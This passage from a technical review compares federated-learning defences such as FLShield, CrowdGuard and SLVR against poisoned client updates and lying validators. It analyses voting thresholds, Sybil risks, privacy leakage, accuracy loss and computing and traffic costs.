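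The timed implementation has a weaker guarantee because it assumes that the nodes are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Protecting against nodes that cheat requires different building blocks, which usually take more computation.

Choosing the nodes from among the clients is also risky. If 10% of clients are malicious and three nodes are drawn at random, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two are malicious. Drawing new nodes in each of 100 rounds would raise the chance of this happening at least once to about 94%. Choi and colleagues leave changing the nodes to future work. A larger group of nodes, or a fixed group of organisations with little reason to collude, would reduce the risk.

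A privacy failure has worse consequences in SLVR than in FLShield or CrowdGuard, where clients keep their data on their own machines. SLVR clients send real training examples to the nodes, although only as shares. If two of three nodes collude, they can read the original examples, such as photographs or patient records, without gradient inversion. A hospital would have to decide whether its privacy rules allow it to send out patient records as shares.

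### Does hiding the test make it worse?

Encryption lets the nodes test unmixed models without exposing them, so SLVR doesn't need mixing for privacy. But Kabir and colleagues also used mixing because models trained on one client's data generalise poorly. SLVR deals with this by averaging over many committee members and rejecting only a small share of clients.

SLVR's accuracy score is still coarse. With ten examples, accuracy can change only in steps of ten percentage points, and a client with evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data would supply about one picture per class. An attack that damages only one class would barely affect the average. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that add noise, reverse updates or change the labels of most or all classes, as well as one designed to beat the defence while lowering overall accuracy. They did not test backdoors or label flipping on a single class, so their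 tests don't establish that SLVR would stop those attacks.

They also tried a confidence score, which averages the highest probability the model gives to any class. They expected a corrupted model to be less confident than an uncorrupted one. But this score ignores the correct labels, so a model trained to label every coat a shirt could score well by doing so confidently.

Choi and colleagues designed the protocol to work with other tests, so in principle the nodes could calculate a better score, FLShield's loss for each class. But at FLShield's minimum of ten examples per class, a validator with ten classes would have to share 100 examples instead of ten, and the nodes would have more to calculate. SLVR shows that clients can test models they cannot read, but no one has yet built and tested a private version of the tests that best detect targeted attacks.

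### What the validators' reports reveal

Validators also disclose something about their own data. In FLShield, a hospital that leaves a rare disease blank in its report reveals to the server that it has seen few cases. The averages it reports for other classes can come from as few as ten examples.

A dishonest server could learn much more. Suppose it sends a hospital a "mixture" that is identical to the global model except that it fails on scans showing a certain implant. If the hospital has 20 test scans in the affected class and one shows the implant, an extra loss of 2.0 on that scan would raise the reported average by 0.1. Without that scan, the average would not change. The server can thus learn something about a single patient without seeing the patient's data.

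FLShield assumes that the server follows the protocol, so its threat model excludes fake requests from the server. CrowdGuard does consider them, so its clients check the server's program before they take part. In SLVR, the individual scores stay hidden.

### What the final model reveals

Even perfect secrecy during the test would not hide the combined update, because every client receives the new global model and can subtract the old one from it. Choi and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues both treat attacks on the combined model as out of scope.

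The risk depends mainly on how many honest updates the combined model contains. SLVR reduces it by keeping a fixed share of clients. If it keeps 90 of 100 clients and 10 are malicious, at least 80 honest updates remain after the ranking, although the length limit may remove some of them. An attacker therefore cannot use false test data to exclude nearly all the honest clients and then read the update of the one that remains.

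A small federation has no such protection. If three hospitals train a model with equal weights and two collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover the third hospital's update exactly. Encryption and protected hardware cannot prevent this, because the colluding hospitals use only the published result and their own updates. Choi and colleagues suggest combining SLVR with differential privacy, which would add noise to the result. With only three hospitals, however, enough noise to hide one hospital's contribution could also hide much of what the model should learn from it.

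## What if the validators lie?

A malicious client acting as a validator can approve a model that an accomplice has poisoned, or reject an honest one. False approvals help only attackers who also submit poisoned models, but false rejections can do damage without any. If validators vote on the combined model, enough false rejections stop the training. If they judge models separately, false rejections remove honest clients' updates and leave the attackers with a larger share of the average.

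The server can't check a validator's report directly because it doesn't have the validator's test data. It can only compare reports, and honest validators also disagree when their data are non-IID. Suppose nine hospitals report that a new model works well, and a tenth reports that it has become much worse at recognising pneumonia. The tenth hospital may be lying to stall the training, or it may be the only one that treats children and so the only one able to notice the damage. Kabir and colleagues call this the validation integrity dilemma.

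### How many votes should it take to reject a model?

BaFFLe's server rejects the combined model if at least $q$ of $n$ validators vote against it. Suppose $f$ of the validators are liars. If $q$ is $f$ or less, the liars can reject any honest model by themselves. If $q$ is more than $n-f$, the honest validators can't reject a poisoned model even when they all vote against it. The threshold therefore has to satisfy

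$$f < q \le n-f$$

With ten validators, $q$ must be 5 or 6 if four of them lie, and no threshold works if five do. Andreina and colleagues also suggest that the server could accept a model by default when some validators don't respond. A liar could then help a poisoned model get accepted by staying silent, and an honest validator whose phone loses its connection would help the attacker by accident.

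This rule assumes that honest validators are always right. If a share $w$ of them reach the wrong verdict, their votes have the same effect as lies, and the condition becomes

$$f + w(n-f) < q \le (1-w)(n-f)$$

If two of the ten validators lie and two of the eight honest ones are mistaken, a threshold $q$ of 5 or 6 still works. If four lie, one mistaken honest validator leaves no workable threshold, because $q$ would have to be both more than 5 and at most 5.

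From their tests with tuned attacks, Andreina and colleagues estimate that 40% to 50% of honest validators might miss a poisoned model, and conclude that ten validators can tolerate three liars. Their own formula gives a much lower limit of one liar if 40% of honest validators are wrong, and none if half are. The estimate of three requires only that the honest validators who spot an attack outnumber the liars, and doesn't account for honest validators who raise false alarms about clean models.

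False alarms are rarer than missed attacks, but they matter when three liars can add their votes to them. The table assumes that each honest validator has a 13.6% false alarm rate, the same as BaFFLe's server with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data. It also assumes that each one spots 60% of poisoned models and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Validators | Votes needed to reject | Poisoned models rejected | Honest models rejected |
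|---|---|---|---|
| 10 honest | 5 | 83% | 0.6% |
| 7 honest, 3 liars | 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 7 honest, 3 liars | 5 | 42% | 24% |
| 7 honest, 3 liars | 6 | 16% | 6% |

With three liars, none of these thresholds works well. At 4, the server discards most honest rounds, and at 6 it accepts most poisoned ones. BaFFLe would do much better against an attack as obvious as the one on FEMNIST, which all the validators spotted. With no false alarms, any threshold from 4 to 7 would then withstand three liars. Andreina and colleagues report no experiment with lying validators, so their detection rates apply only to honest ones.

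### Comparing whole ballots

A BaFFLe validator casts one vote per round, which gives the server little evidence for identifying liars. In CrowdGuard, each validator votes on every submitted model, so the server can compare the validators' lists of votes.

Rieger and colleagues show why relying on a simple majority of these votes is fragile. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious, and each submits a poisoned model and votes to clear all nine. The 11 honest validators can outvote them, but if one honest validator misses a poisoned model, the vote on that model is tied at ten each, and the server has no majority for removing it.

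CrowdGuard combines the votes in two steps, which Rieger and colleagues call stacked clustering. The server first sorts the lists into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller cluster, because it assumes that most validators are honest. It then takes a majority vote among the rest. In the example, the honest lists differ from one another by at most one vote, while each liar's list differs from the honest lists by eight or nine. The server therefore discards the nine liars' lists, and the remaining validators reject the disputed model by ten votes to one.

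A more careful group of liars could exploit the same mistake. They could vote honestly on eight of the poisoned models and clear only the ninth. If one honest validator also missed the ninth, ten validators would flag it and ten would clear it, and their lists would otherwise be identical. Clustering could not break this tie. The attackers would have to give up eight poisoned models for a chance to get one accepted, and guess which one an honest validator would miss.

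Clustering also fails if too many honest validators see nothing wrong. If four of the 11 honest validators cleared every model because their data didn't reveal the attack, their lists would match those of nine liars who did the same. The server would keep these 13 lists and discard the seven from validators who had found the poison. A simple majority vote would fail here too.

BaFFLe's rule requires the operator to estimate how many validators lie and how often honest ones make mistakes. CrowdGuard's rule requires only that liars are a minority and that honest validators mostly agree, which makes it easier to use. But it needs votes on many separate models, so it can't replace BaFFLe's rule when secure aggregation hides those models.

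### How FLShield filters reports

FLShield's validators report the change in loss for each class instead of voting. A validator that tests ten mixtures on ten classes sends 100 entries, some of which may be blank.

The server first fills in the missing results. By default, it repeatedly predicts each one from the others until the predictions settle. Kabir and colleagues compared this method with four others by deleting some results at random. They found that even replacing each missing result with a mean or median worked nearly as well, which they attribute to the close agreement among honest reports.

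The server then looks for reports that lie far from the rest. The default method, called an elliptic envelope, fits an ellipse around the main group of reports and discards those well outside it. Because the ellipse accounts for how the numbers vary together, the method can detect a report whose values each look ordinary but form an unusual combination.

With 100 numbers per report and only 10 to 25 validators, the server has too few reports to determine such an ellipse reliably. This did not seem to matter in the experiments, where two other methods, including the local outlier factor that BaFFLe uses, gave the same results. With each method, the server rejected every malicious update and accepted 86.67% of the honest ones, on both IID and non-IID data.

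Filling in the blanks before removing the liars may create a weakness for rare classes. Suppose only two of six honest validators have enough scans of a rare disease, but four liars claim to have enough too. Although the liars are only four of the ten validators, they would supply four of the six results for that disease, all false. The server would then use those six results to estimate what the other four honest validators would have reported. Deleting results at random doesn't test for this, because it leaves every class with roughly the same share of blanks.

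### Two attacks on the filter

To get a poisoned mixture accepted, liars have to change its rank without sending reports that look like outliers. The average of all the reports determines the rank, so $f$ liars among $n$ validators who want to raise a mixture's average by $\Delta$ must each exaggerate by

$$\frac{n}{f}\,\Delta$$

Suppose a poisoned mixture raises the loss on cars by 0.05, a score of −0.05, while honest mixtures score 0.08. Four liars among ten validators would each have to report 0.275 to bring the poisoned mixture's average up to 0.08, which would stand out if the honest reports were all close to −0.05. If a subtler attack gave the poisoned mixture a true score of 0.06, they would only need to report 0.11. They could make the lie less conspicuous by also lowering their scores for honest mixtures, so that each number changed less.

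Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks of this kind and gave the attackers more knowledge than they would usually have, including good information about what honest validators would report.

The adaptive attack treats the false reports $R$ as the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\max_R\; S_{\text{poisoned}}(R) - \lambda_1 S_{\text{honest}}(R) - \lambda_2\, d(R)$$

Here $S_{\text{poisoned}}$ and $S_{\text{honest}}$ measure the worst-class scores that the liars give to the two kinds of mixture, and $d$ measures how far their reports are from the average honest report. The attacker adjusts the numbers over 1,000 steps and simulates FLShield to find the best weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

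In the advanced attack, each lying validator tests the mixtures properly, then changes its results as little as possible. It raises the scores of poisoned mixtures and lowers those of honest ones, concentrating on the classes that decide the ranking. Kabir and colleagues say that finding the smallest sufficient change is mathematically intractable, so they use an approximate method.

They ran both attacks on CIFAR-10, combined with either label flipping or a backdoor split among several attackers. The true positive rate stayed at 100% in every case except one. When the advanced attack accompanied the backdoor, the cluster version rejected 90% of malicious updates and accepted 90% of honest ones, down from 100% for both. Backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.73% to 2.47%, so the few malicious updates that got through did little harm. The backdoor was probably the harder case because the gap between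 honest and poisoned mixtures was smaller than with label flipping, which left lying validators a smaller difference to hide.

Under label flipping with the advanced attack, removing the filter cut the true positive rate from 100% to 10%, and the server accepted only about 27% of honest updates. Recall on the attacked class was 16%, compared with 83% with the filter and 51% in the earlier test with no defence. Validation without a check on the validators was worse than plain averaging because lying validators used it to exclude honest clients.

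Kabir and colleagues argue that any attack designed against FLShield will fail if no false report can both escape the filter and improve a poisoned mixture's rank enough. Two search methods failed to find such a report, but this does not prove that none exists, and the advanced attack partly succeeded. An attacker could also weaken the poison so that a smaller lie would be enough. The researchers did not search for the best combination of poison and false reports, which would be a harder test of the filter.

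The number of validators mattered little in a test against the backdoor. The true positive rate was 100% with 15, 20 and 25 validators and slightly lower with ten.

### How SLVR limits each liar's influence

In SLVR, clients supply hidden test examples instead of votes or scores, and the computing nodes calculate the scores, so a client can lie only by supplying false examples. It could flip the labels to make honest models look bad. It could also submit ten pictures of green cars labelled as birds, on which a backdoored model would get full marks and an honest one would get none.

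Because nobody sees the scores, the nodes limit how much liars can change the result instead of looking for them. They give each model a committee of $2m_c+1$ clients, where $m_c$ is the number of attackers the operator expects, and take the trimmed mean of the committee's scores.

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a committee of 21 has about two liars on average. The nodes remove the five highest and five lowest scores, which eliminates the scores of up to five liars who all exaggerate in the same direction. Liars can still shift the average. If two of them give a model the maximum score, the nodes remove those two scores and three honest ones from the top, but five honest ones from the bottom. This raises the average slightly, but it stays within the range of the honest scores.

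False scores can enter the average when six or more liars sit on one committee. Each committee has about a 0.5% chance of this. Choi and colleagues use a committee for each of the 100 clients, so it would happen about once every two rounds. One false score among the 11 that remain would raise the average by at least 0.09 if the true score were zero or lower.

In the worst case, all ten liars would sit on the same committee. The nodes would remove five of their scores and average the other five with six honest ones. If the liars gave a poisoned model a score of 1 and its true score was −0.2, the average would be

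$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 6 \times (-0.2)}{11} \approx 0.35$$

This would put a harmful model near the top of the ranking. The chance of drawing such a committee is only about one in 50 million, but the example shows that an honest majority doesn't guarantee an honest score under this rule. The median would give that guarantee, because at least 11 of the 21 scores are honest. But with only ten examples per client, many models would have the same median score.

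The operator must also choose $m_c$ well. If it expects 10 attackers among 100 clients but there are 20, about a fifth of the committees will have six or more liars. The server will also keep 90 updates when only 80 are honest, so it will accept at least ten poisoned ones unless the limit on length removes them. If the operator expects 20 attackers and there are none, SLVR will discard 20 honest updates in every round.

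### Why the most extreme score is the best lie

An SLVR score is the difference between two accuracies, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Choi and colleagues sketch a proof that lying validators can do no better than to score every malicious client's model 1 and every honest client's model −1.

The argument compares this extreme lie with any milder one:

1. Raising a liar's score for a malicious model can't lower that model's trimmed mean, and the lie doesn't affect the scores based on honest clients' examples.
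2. Lowering a liar's score for an honest model can't raise that model's trimmed mean.
3. Switching to the extreme lie therefore never lowers a malicious model's place in the ranking.
4. Any malicious update that the server would have accepted under the milder lie will still be accepted. If the server would have rejected an update, the attacker can send another that it will reject, or refrain from sending one.

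The attacker can repeat this in every round to reach any final model that milder lies could have produced. The same strategy would work poorly against FLShield, which discards reports that look abnormal. In SLVR, an extreme score has no downside for a lying validator, because the nodes remove a fixed number of scores no matter how plausible the rest look.

Because of the theorem, researchers need to test only one way of lying. Choi and colleagues let their simulated attackers set the scores directly, which gives them more power than real attackers have. To give an honest model a score of −1, a client would need examples that the old global model classified perfectly and the honest client's new model got entirely wrong. Such examples are unlikely to exist when the two models are similar.

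For this reason, Choi and colleagues call their results an empirical lower bound on SLVR's robustness. This is right for the lies, but it doesn't follow for the poisoned updates, because the theorem shows that some set of updates will do the most damage alongside extreme scores, but not how to find them. In the experiments, attackers pushed the model in a harmful direction as far as they could while keeping its accuracy on their own data in the top half of the honest models. But SLVR accepts the top 90% of models when 10% of clients are malicious, and the liars' scores should improve the poisoned models' rank further, so attackers who pushed harder might have done more harm.

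### How well did SLVR withstand the attack?

The table shows the global model's accuracy after 500 rounds, averaged over ten runs, with 10% of the clients malicious. Each defence faced an attack designed to beat it. The other defences don't use clients as validators, so the attackers only had to shape the updates they sent.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
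| Length limit based on clients' updates | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Length limit based on server data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from the server's reference update | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Direction of the update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR, accuracy score | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| SLVR, confidence score | 97.0% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 73.5% |

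Under the attack designed for SLVR, it kept about 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other defences fell to between 12% and 29%. All the defences reached 77% to 80% against simpler attacks, such as added noise or reversed updates, so SLVR lost only a few percentage points to the attack designed for it. On MNIST, the best of the other defences came within one percentage point of SLVR. With 20% of clients malicious, SLVR still reached 72% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds.

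These results are good evidence that validation can still help against attacks on overall accuracy when a minority of validators lie. But Choi and colleagues don't report results for the same poisoned updates with honest validators, so it is unclear how much of the small loss came from lying. The attack was also not a backdoor. A backdoored model may do almost as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary data, so a few false scores could get it accepted.

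### What if fake clients outnumber real ones?

All four defences assume that most validators are honest. Their methods of combining reports can correct for a lying minority, but if most reports are false and agree with one another, the honest reports become the outliers.

When the server draws validators at random, most of them can be malicious in some rounds even if most clients are honest. If 40% of clients are malicious, the chance that most validators are malicious is about 15% with 25 validators and 2% with 101. Drawing more validators helps as long as most clients are honest, but if 60% are malicious, it makes a malicious majority more likely.

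An attacker can also register fake clients (a Sybil attack), as Kabir and colleagues assume. In a federation with 1,000 real clients, an attacker needs 667 fake ones to make up 40% of the total and 1,000 to make up half. Whether most clients are honest then depends much more on how hard it is to create an account than on how many real participants are dishonest.

Fake clients can also be available more often than real ones. Suppose 10,000 people have joined a federation, but only 500 of their phones (5%) are charging and connected at any moment. An attacker with 500 fake clients that are always online would control less than 5% of the accounts but half of the available clients. An operator who judges the danger by counting registered accounts could badly underestimate it.

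A record of who lied does little against fake clients that leave after one attack. The server could require accounts to be several months old before they can validate. This would slow an attacker, but a patient one could create accounts in advance. A record of disagreements would also count against honest clients with unusual data.

The operator could instead choose validators only from clients whose identity it has checked. This is easy in a federation of hospitals or banks, where the operator usually knows who the members are, although a real member can still lie. It is harder with phones, where strict checks would exclude many users and the remaining validators might not represent everyone else. If the operator can neither check identities nor make fake accounts hard to create, a small clean dataset of its own is safer than clients' reports, because fake clients can't outvote it.

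## What does validation cost in accuracy, computing and traffic?

In every round, even when no client is malicious, validation requires clients to download and run models that other clients have trained. It can also take data away from training and discard useful updates.

### Data held back for testing

FLShield's clients set aside 30% of their data for tests. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 100 clients had 500 pictures each, so 15,000 of the 50,000 pictures were not used to train the model. Kabir and colleagues write that this does not affect performance at all, and cite their main results as evidence. But those results compare FLShield with other defences and with a perfect filter during an attack, and do not compare training on 70% of the data with training on all of it. The paper does not specify whether clients in the perfect-filter runs also held data back. If they did, that comparison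 can't show any resulting loss of accuracy.

The loss probably matters most for small clients. A validator needs at least ten held-out examples of a class to report on it, so a clinic that holds back 30% of its data needs at least 34 cases of a disease to report on that disease. With 30 cases, it would hold back nine for testing and still have to leave the entry blank. A large client with 10,000 examples spread evenly over ten classes would hold back 3,000 but use at most 300 in any one test. It could instead hold back 30 examples per class and lose only 3% of its training data.

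The other designs avoid this drawback by testing on data that clients also train on. FedReview's reviewers use their training data, and SLVR's clients share a random subset of theirs. A model can look better than it is when tested on examples it has already learned from. This should matter little when a client tests another client's model, but more in FLShield, where the mixture of updates being tested may include the validator's own.

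### Honest updates thrown away

A server that always keeps a fixed share $\kappa$ of the updates must discard some honest ones whenever attackers are rarer than it assumes. If a share $m$ of the updates is malicious, the most it can accept is

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\kappa}{1-m}\right)$$

of the honest updates. The table applies this to FLShield's per-client version, which keeps half, and to SLVR when it expects 10% of clients to be malicious and so keeps 90%. It ignores SLVR's limit on length and assumes that both defences rank every honest update above every poisoned one.

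| Malicious clients | Honest updates accepted, FLShield | Honest updates accepted, SLVR | Poisoned share of what SLVR accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 63% | 100% | 11% |
| 40% | 83% | 100% | 33% |

FLShield therefore wastes the most work when nobody attacks, whereas SLVR never wastes more than a tenth of the honest updates.

The per-client version reportedly accepted 86.67% of honest updates, close to this ceiling. That is 13 out of 15, as would fit a round of 25 clients with ten attackers. However, Kabir and colleagues report the same rate for CIFAR-10, where ten clients seem to have trained in each round. With exactly four attackers among them, the ceiling would be 83%, so the number of attackers may have varied a little between rounds. The cluster version accepted 91% of honest updates under label flipping and 100% under the backdoor.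 It could accept more because half of the clusters can contain more than half of the clients.

Discarding honest updates at random does limited harm. If the updates' errors are independent, averaging half as many makes the error of the average about 1.4 times as large. The server can make up for this by drawing twice as many clients, but this doubles the amount of training.

Systematically discarding honest models can be much worse. In *CrowdGuard*'s one-round comparison, where each client held pictures of a single class, the FoolsGold defence accepted only one of the 11 honest models, and accuracy fell to 10%. Krum, another defence, also kept a single model, a poisoned one, yet accuracy was 63.8%, slightly higher than with no attack. The poisoned model probably did well because the attackers had kept it close to the previous global model, whereas an honest client's model may have learned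 to recognise little except its own class.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

The fairest way to measure the loss in accuracy is to run a defence with no attackers and compare it with plain averaging. Zheng and colleagues did this and found that FedReview's accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point of plain averaging's on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. CrowdGuard accepted every model in its attack-free test, so it can't have changed the average.

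The evidence is weaker for the other two designs. FLShield's accuracy results all come from federations under attack, as do those in Choi and colleagues' main comparison of SLVR with other defences. FLShield's results are still reassuring, because it matched the perfect filter even though it discarded some honest updates. But a run without attacks would be a harder test, because FLShield would then discard half of the honest updates instead of about 13%.

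### Do clients with rare data lose out?

Average accuracy can hide a large loss for a few clients. Suppose 2% of a federation's patients are children, and a defence that keeps rejecting updates from the children's hospital lowers accuracy on those patients from 80% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between runs.

FLShield's worst-class score could produce this outcome. Suppose the children's hospital contributes an update that lowers the loss on a rare childhood disease by 0.50 but raises the loss on a common adult disease by 0.02, giving it a score of −0.02. An update that lowers the loss on every disease by 0.01 scores 0.01 and ranks higher. Mixing would shrink all these numbers, but an improvement in one class still could not make up for a small decline in another. Most validators would also have too few cases of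 the childhood disease to notice the improvement.

The server could give extra weight to classes that the models handle badly, as FedVal does. But a large reward for improving on rare classes would give lying validators more to exploit.

Two experiments come close to measuring the harm, and both had encouraging results. CrowdGuard's test without attackers included a large group of similar clients, and the defence still accepted every client outside that group. SLVR's model learned to read house numbers in photos, although only 20 of about 100 clients held such photos.

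SLVR may have succeeded there largely because it discards few updates. If it was set to expect 10% attackers, as in the poisoning tests, it would have removed 10 to 12 updates per round. Even if all of these came from the 20 clients with photographs, at least eight of those clients would still have contributed. A server that kept only the top half of updates could have excluded all 20. Choi and colleagues measured accuracy on the two kinds of digits together and did not count how often each client's update passed.

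A better test would record how often each client's update is accepted and compare the model's accuracy on that client's own data with and without the defence. FLShield's server could easily keep such a record. Under SLVR, nobody learns whose update passed, so a hospital excluded in every round could only infer this from the shared model's continued poor performance on its patients.

### How much more data has to move?

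A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters takes about 45 MB. In ordinary training with 25 clients per round, the server sends 25 copies and receives 25 back, which is about 2.3 GB. The table shows what testing adds, assuming ten validators per model for voting and for FLShield, and three testers for each of five groups in Zhao and colleagues' method.

| What the clients test | Extra copies | Extra data |
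|---|---|---|
| The combined model only | 10 | 0.45 GB |
| The combined model and 20 earlier ones (BaFFLe) | 210 | 9.5 GB |
| Five random groups of updates (Zhao and colleagues) | 15 | 0.7 GB |
| Four cluster mixtures (FLShield) | 40 | 1.8 GB |
| 25 per-client mixtures (FLShield) | 250 | 11.3 GB |
| Every other client's model (CrowdGuard) | 600 | 27 GB |
| Every model, by 25 reviewers (FedReview) | 625 | 28 GB |

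Voting on the combined model seems to add the least traffic, and validators that go on to train that model, as in BaFFLe, would have to download it anyway. But a BaFFLe validator also needs the recent models for comparison. A hospital that takes part in every round can store them, whereas a phone that the server picks once a month would have to download nearly all of them. Rejecting a round also wastes the traffic from that round's ordinary training.

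FLShield's figures could be higher too, because the published algorithm sends each validator the previous global model along with the mixture. If ten different clients test each of the 25 mixtures and none of them has the global model yet, the extra traffic doubles to 22.5 GB.

The gap in traffic between the designs widens as federations grow. With 100 clients per round, ordinary training moves 9 GB. FLShield's per-client version would add 45 GB, and sending every model to every other client would add about 446 GB. The cluster version would add only 1.8 GB if the server found four clusters, though it may find many more.

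The burden on each device matters as much as the total, because few people would want their phone to spend minutes downloading data for a better keyboard. A client that only trains downloads 45 MB in a round. A FedReview reviewer in the same round downloads 25 updates, or 1.1 GB, which takes seven and a half minutes at 20 megabits per second.

### How long does testing take?

Choi and colleagues timed each part of SLVR with all three computing nodes running on a single laptop. They simulated a local network with a delay of one millisecond and a wide-area network with a delay of 20 milliseconds. These are the results with 20 clients and ten test examples from each validator.

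| Model and check | Local network | Wide-area network | Data moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, length of updates | 1.8 s | 8.9 s | 84 MB |
| LeNet-5, accuracy | 20 s | 175 s | 70 MB |
| ResNet-18, length of updates | 370 s | 818 s | 9.6 GB |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 429 s | 3,471 s | 2.2 GB |
| ResNet-18, confidence | 217 s | 1,746 s | 1.1 GB |

The accuracy check on ResNet-18 takes almost an hour over the wide-area network, although sending its 2.2 GB at the simulated 200 megabits per second would take about a minute and a half. The nodes must therefore spend most of that hour waiting for one another's messages. Placing them closer together would shorten the check much more than increasing their bandwidth.

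Even these times may cover only one client's model. With 10% of clients malicious, SLVR's check committees have three members in a federation of ten clients and five in a federation of 20. Testing every client's model on each member's data would take 30 tests in the smaller federation and 100 in the larger one. But the time for ResNet-18 over the wide-area network rose only from 2,085 to 3,471 seconds, a factor of 1.66, which is almost exactly the ratio between the committee sizes.

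If this reading is right, testing all 20 models one after another would take about 2.4 hours per round on the local network and 19 hours on the wide-area one. Choi and colleagues point out that better hardware can run the tests in parallel. With enough machines, a round might still take an hour, so the 500 rounds in their accuracy experiments would take about 20 days.

Those accuracy experiments also had 100 clients, so the committees would have 21 members. If the time keeps growing with committee size, checking one ResNet-18 would take about four hours over the wide-area network. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to more clients and larger models remains computationally intensive. Their claim that the checks finish in reasonable time holds for LeNet-5, but for ResNet-18 it holds only if the nodes share a fast local network and run many tests at once.

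CrowdGuard is far quicker because its validators work on unencrypted numbers inside protected hardware. Validating 20 models in an Intel enclave took 29.5 seconds on average, including 19.7 seconds to run the models. (The paper's discussion section gives the total as 25.5 seconds.) That is about 60% longer than the 18.1 seconds it took on the same processor without an enclave. With a graphics card, it took 12.8 seconds. Rieger and colleagues seem to have run everything on one server, so the four seconds they measured for transmitting models may not reflect a real network.

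They consider this overhead acceptable because training takes much longer, but a rough count suggests that testing took about 70% as much computation as training in their standard setup. Learning from an example takes about three times as much computation as testing on it, since the client also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Each client trained for ten passes over its data, equivalent to about 30 testing passes. As a validator, it then tested 20 submitted models and the global model on the same data, which took 21 passes. With 100 clients, testing would take over three times as much computation as training, because each client would have to test five times as many submitted models while its own training stayed the same.

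Clients could reduce this by testing on a sample of their data, as Rieger and colleagues suggest. Sampling would also save memory. A validator has to hold 94,218 numbers describing the hidden layers for each picture, or about 1 GB for 2,560 pictures. A server has enough memory for that, but many enclaves on smaller devices don't.

Kabir and colleagues give no running times for FLShield, but the work can be estimated with the same kind of count. A client with 500 pictures that tests 25 mixtures on the 150 it held back does about as much work as it would in three or four training passes. Testing four cluster mixtures takes less work than a single pass. In the per-client version, the server also has to compare every pair of updates, which takes 300 comparisons for 25 clients and about 500,000 for 1,000.

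### Which designs suit hospitals, and which suit phones?

CrowdGuard adds modest overhead for a group of around 20 hospitals with suitable processors. Each hospital would download 19 models of 45 MB per round, which takes about 34 seconds at 200 megabits per second, and spend about half a minute testing them. Rieger and colleagues designed it for this setting, in which a few computing centres work together, and they acknowledge that the overhead may become a problem with many participants. Hospitals without such processors could use FLShield's per-client version. Voting on the combined model adds the least overhead for hospitals that store the earlier models, but one malicious member could stall training.

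Every option may take less computing and traffic for banks, because models for tables of loan records can be much smaller than models for images. A network the size of LeNet-5 takes up 0.24 MB, so sending 600 extra copies would move 144 MB, less than four copies of the ResNet-18. Nodes running SLVR could test 20 such models over the wide-area network in about an hour, even one at a time, so a consortium that trains overnight could fit in several rounds.

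Phones need a design in which each device tests very little. FLShield's cluster version fits best, because the server draws validators separately for each mixture. With thousands of phones, each might test a single mixture and so download at most 90 MB, including the global model. Zhao and colleagues' grouped testing requires similarly little work from each phone, but its random groups mix honest and poisoned updates more often. BaFFLe would suit phones if they didn't have to download the earlier models.

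SLVR runs its tests on the computing nodes, so phones do little of the work, but its committees must grow with the number of possible attackers. If 100 of 1,000 clients might be malicious, each model needs a committee of 201. At the measured rate, validating one ResNet-18 over a wide-area network would then take about 39 hours.

### From experiments to real use

The costs reported for FLShield, CrowdGuard and SLVR come from simulated federations, so they leave out the effects of slow connections, phones that drop out and hospitals with old hardware. Rieger and colleagues took a step towards using CrowdGuard in practice by publishing their code and starting to build the defence into OpenFL, an open-source library for federated learning. Their example of a suitable project is the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, in which medical institutions train a model together without pooling their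 scans.

Validation has already worked at scale in a different setting, when Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B over the internet. Their validators ranked only a few participants in each round, which kept the overhead low. They could also test on public text, so the project did not need to hide models or protect private test data.
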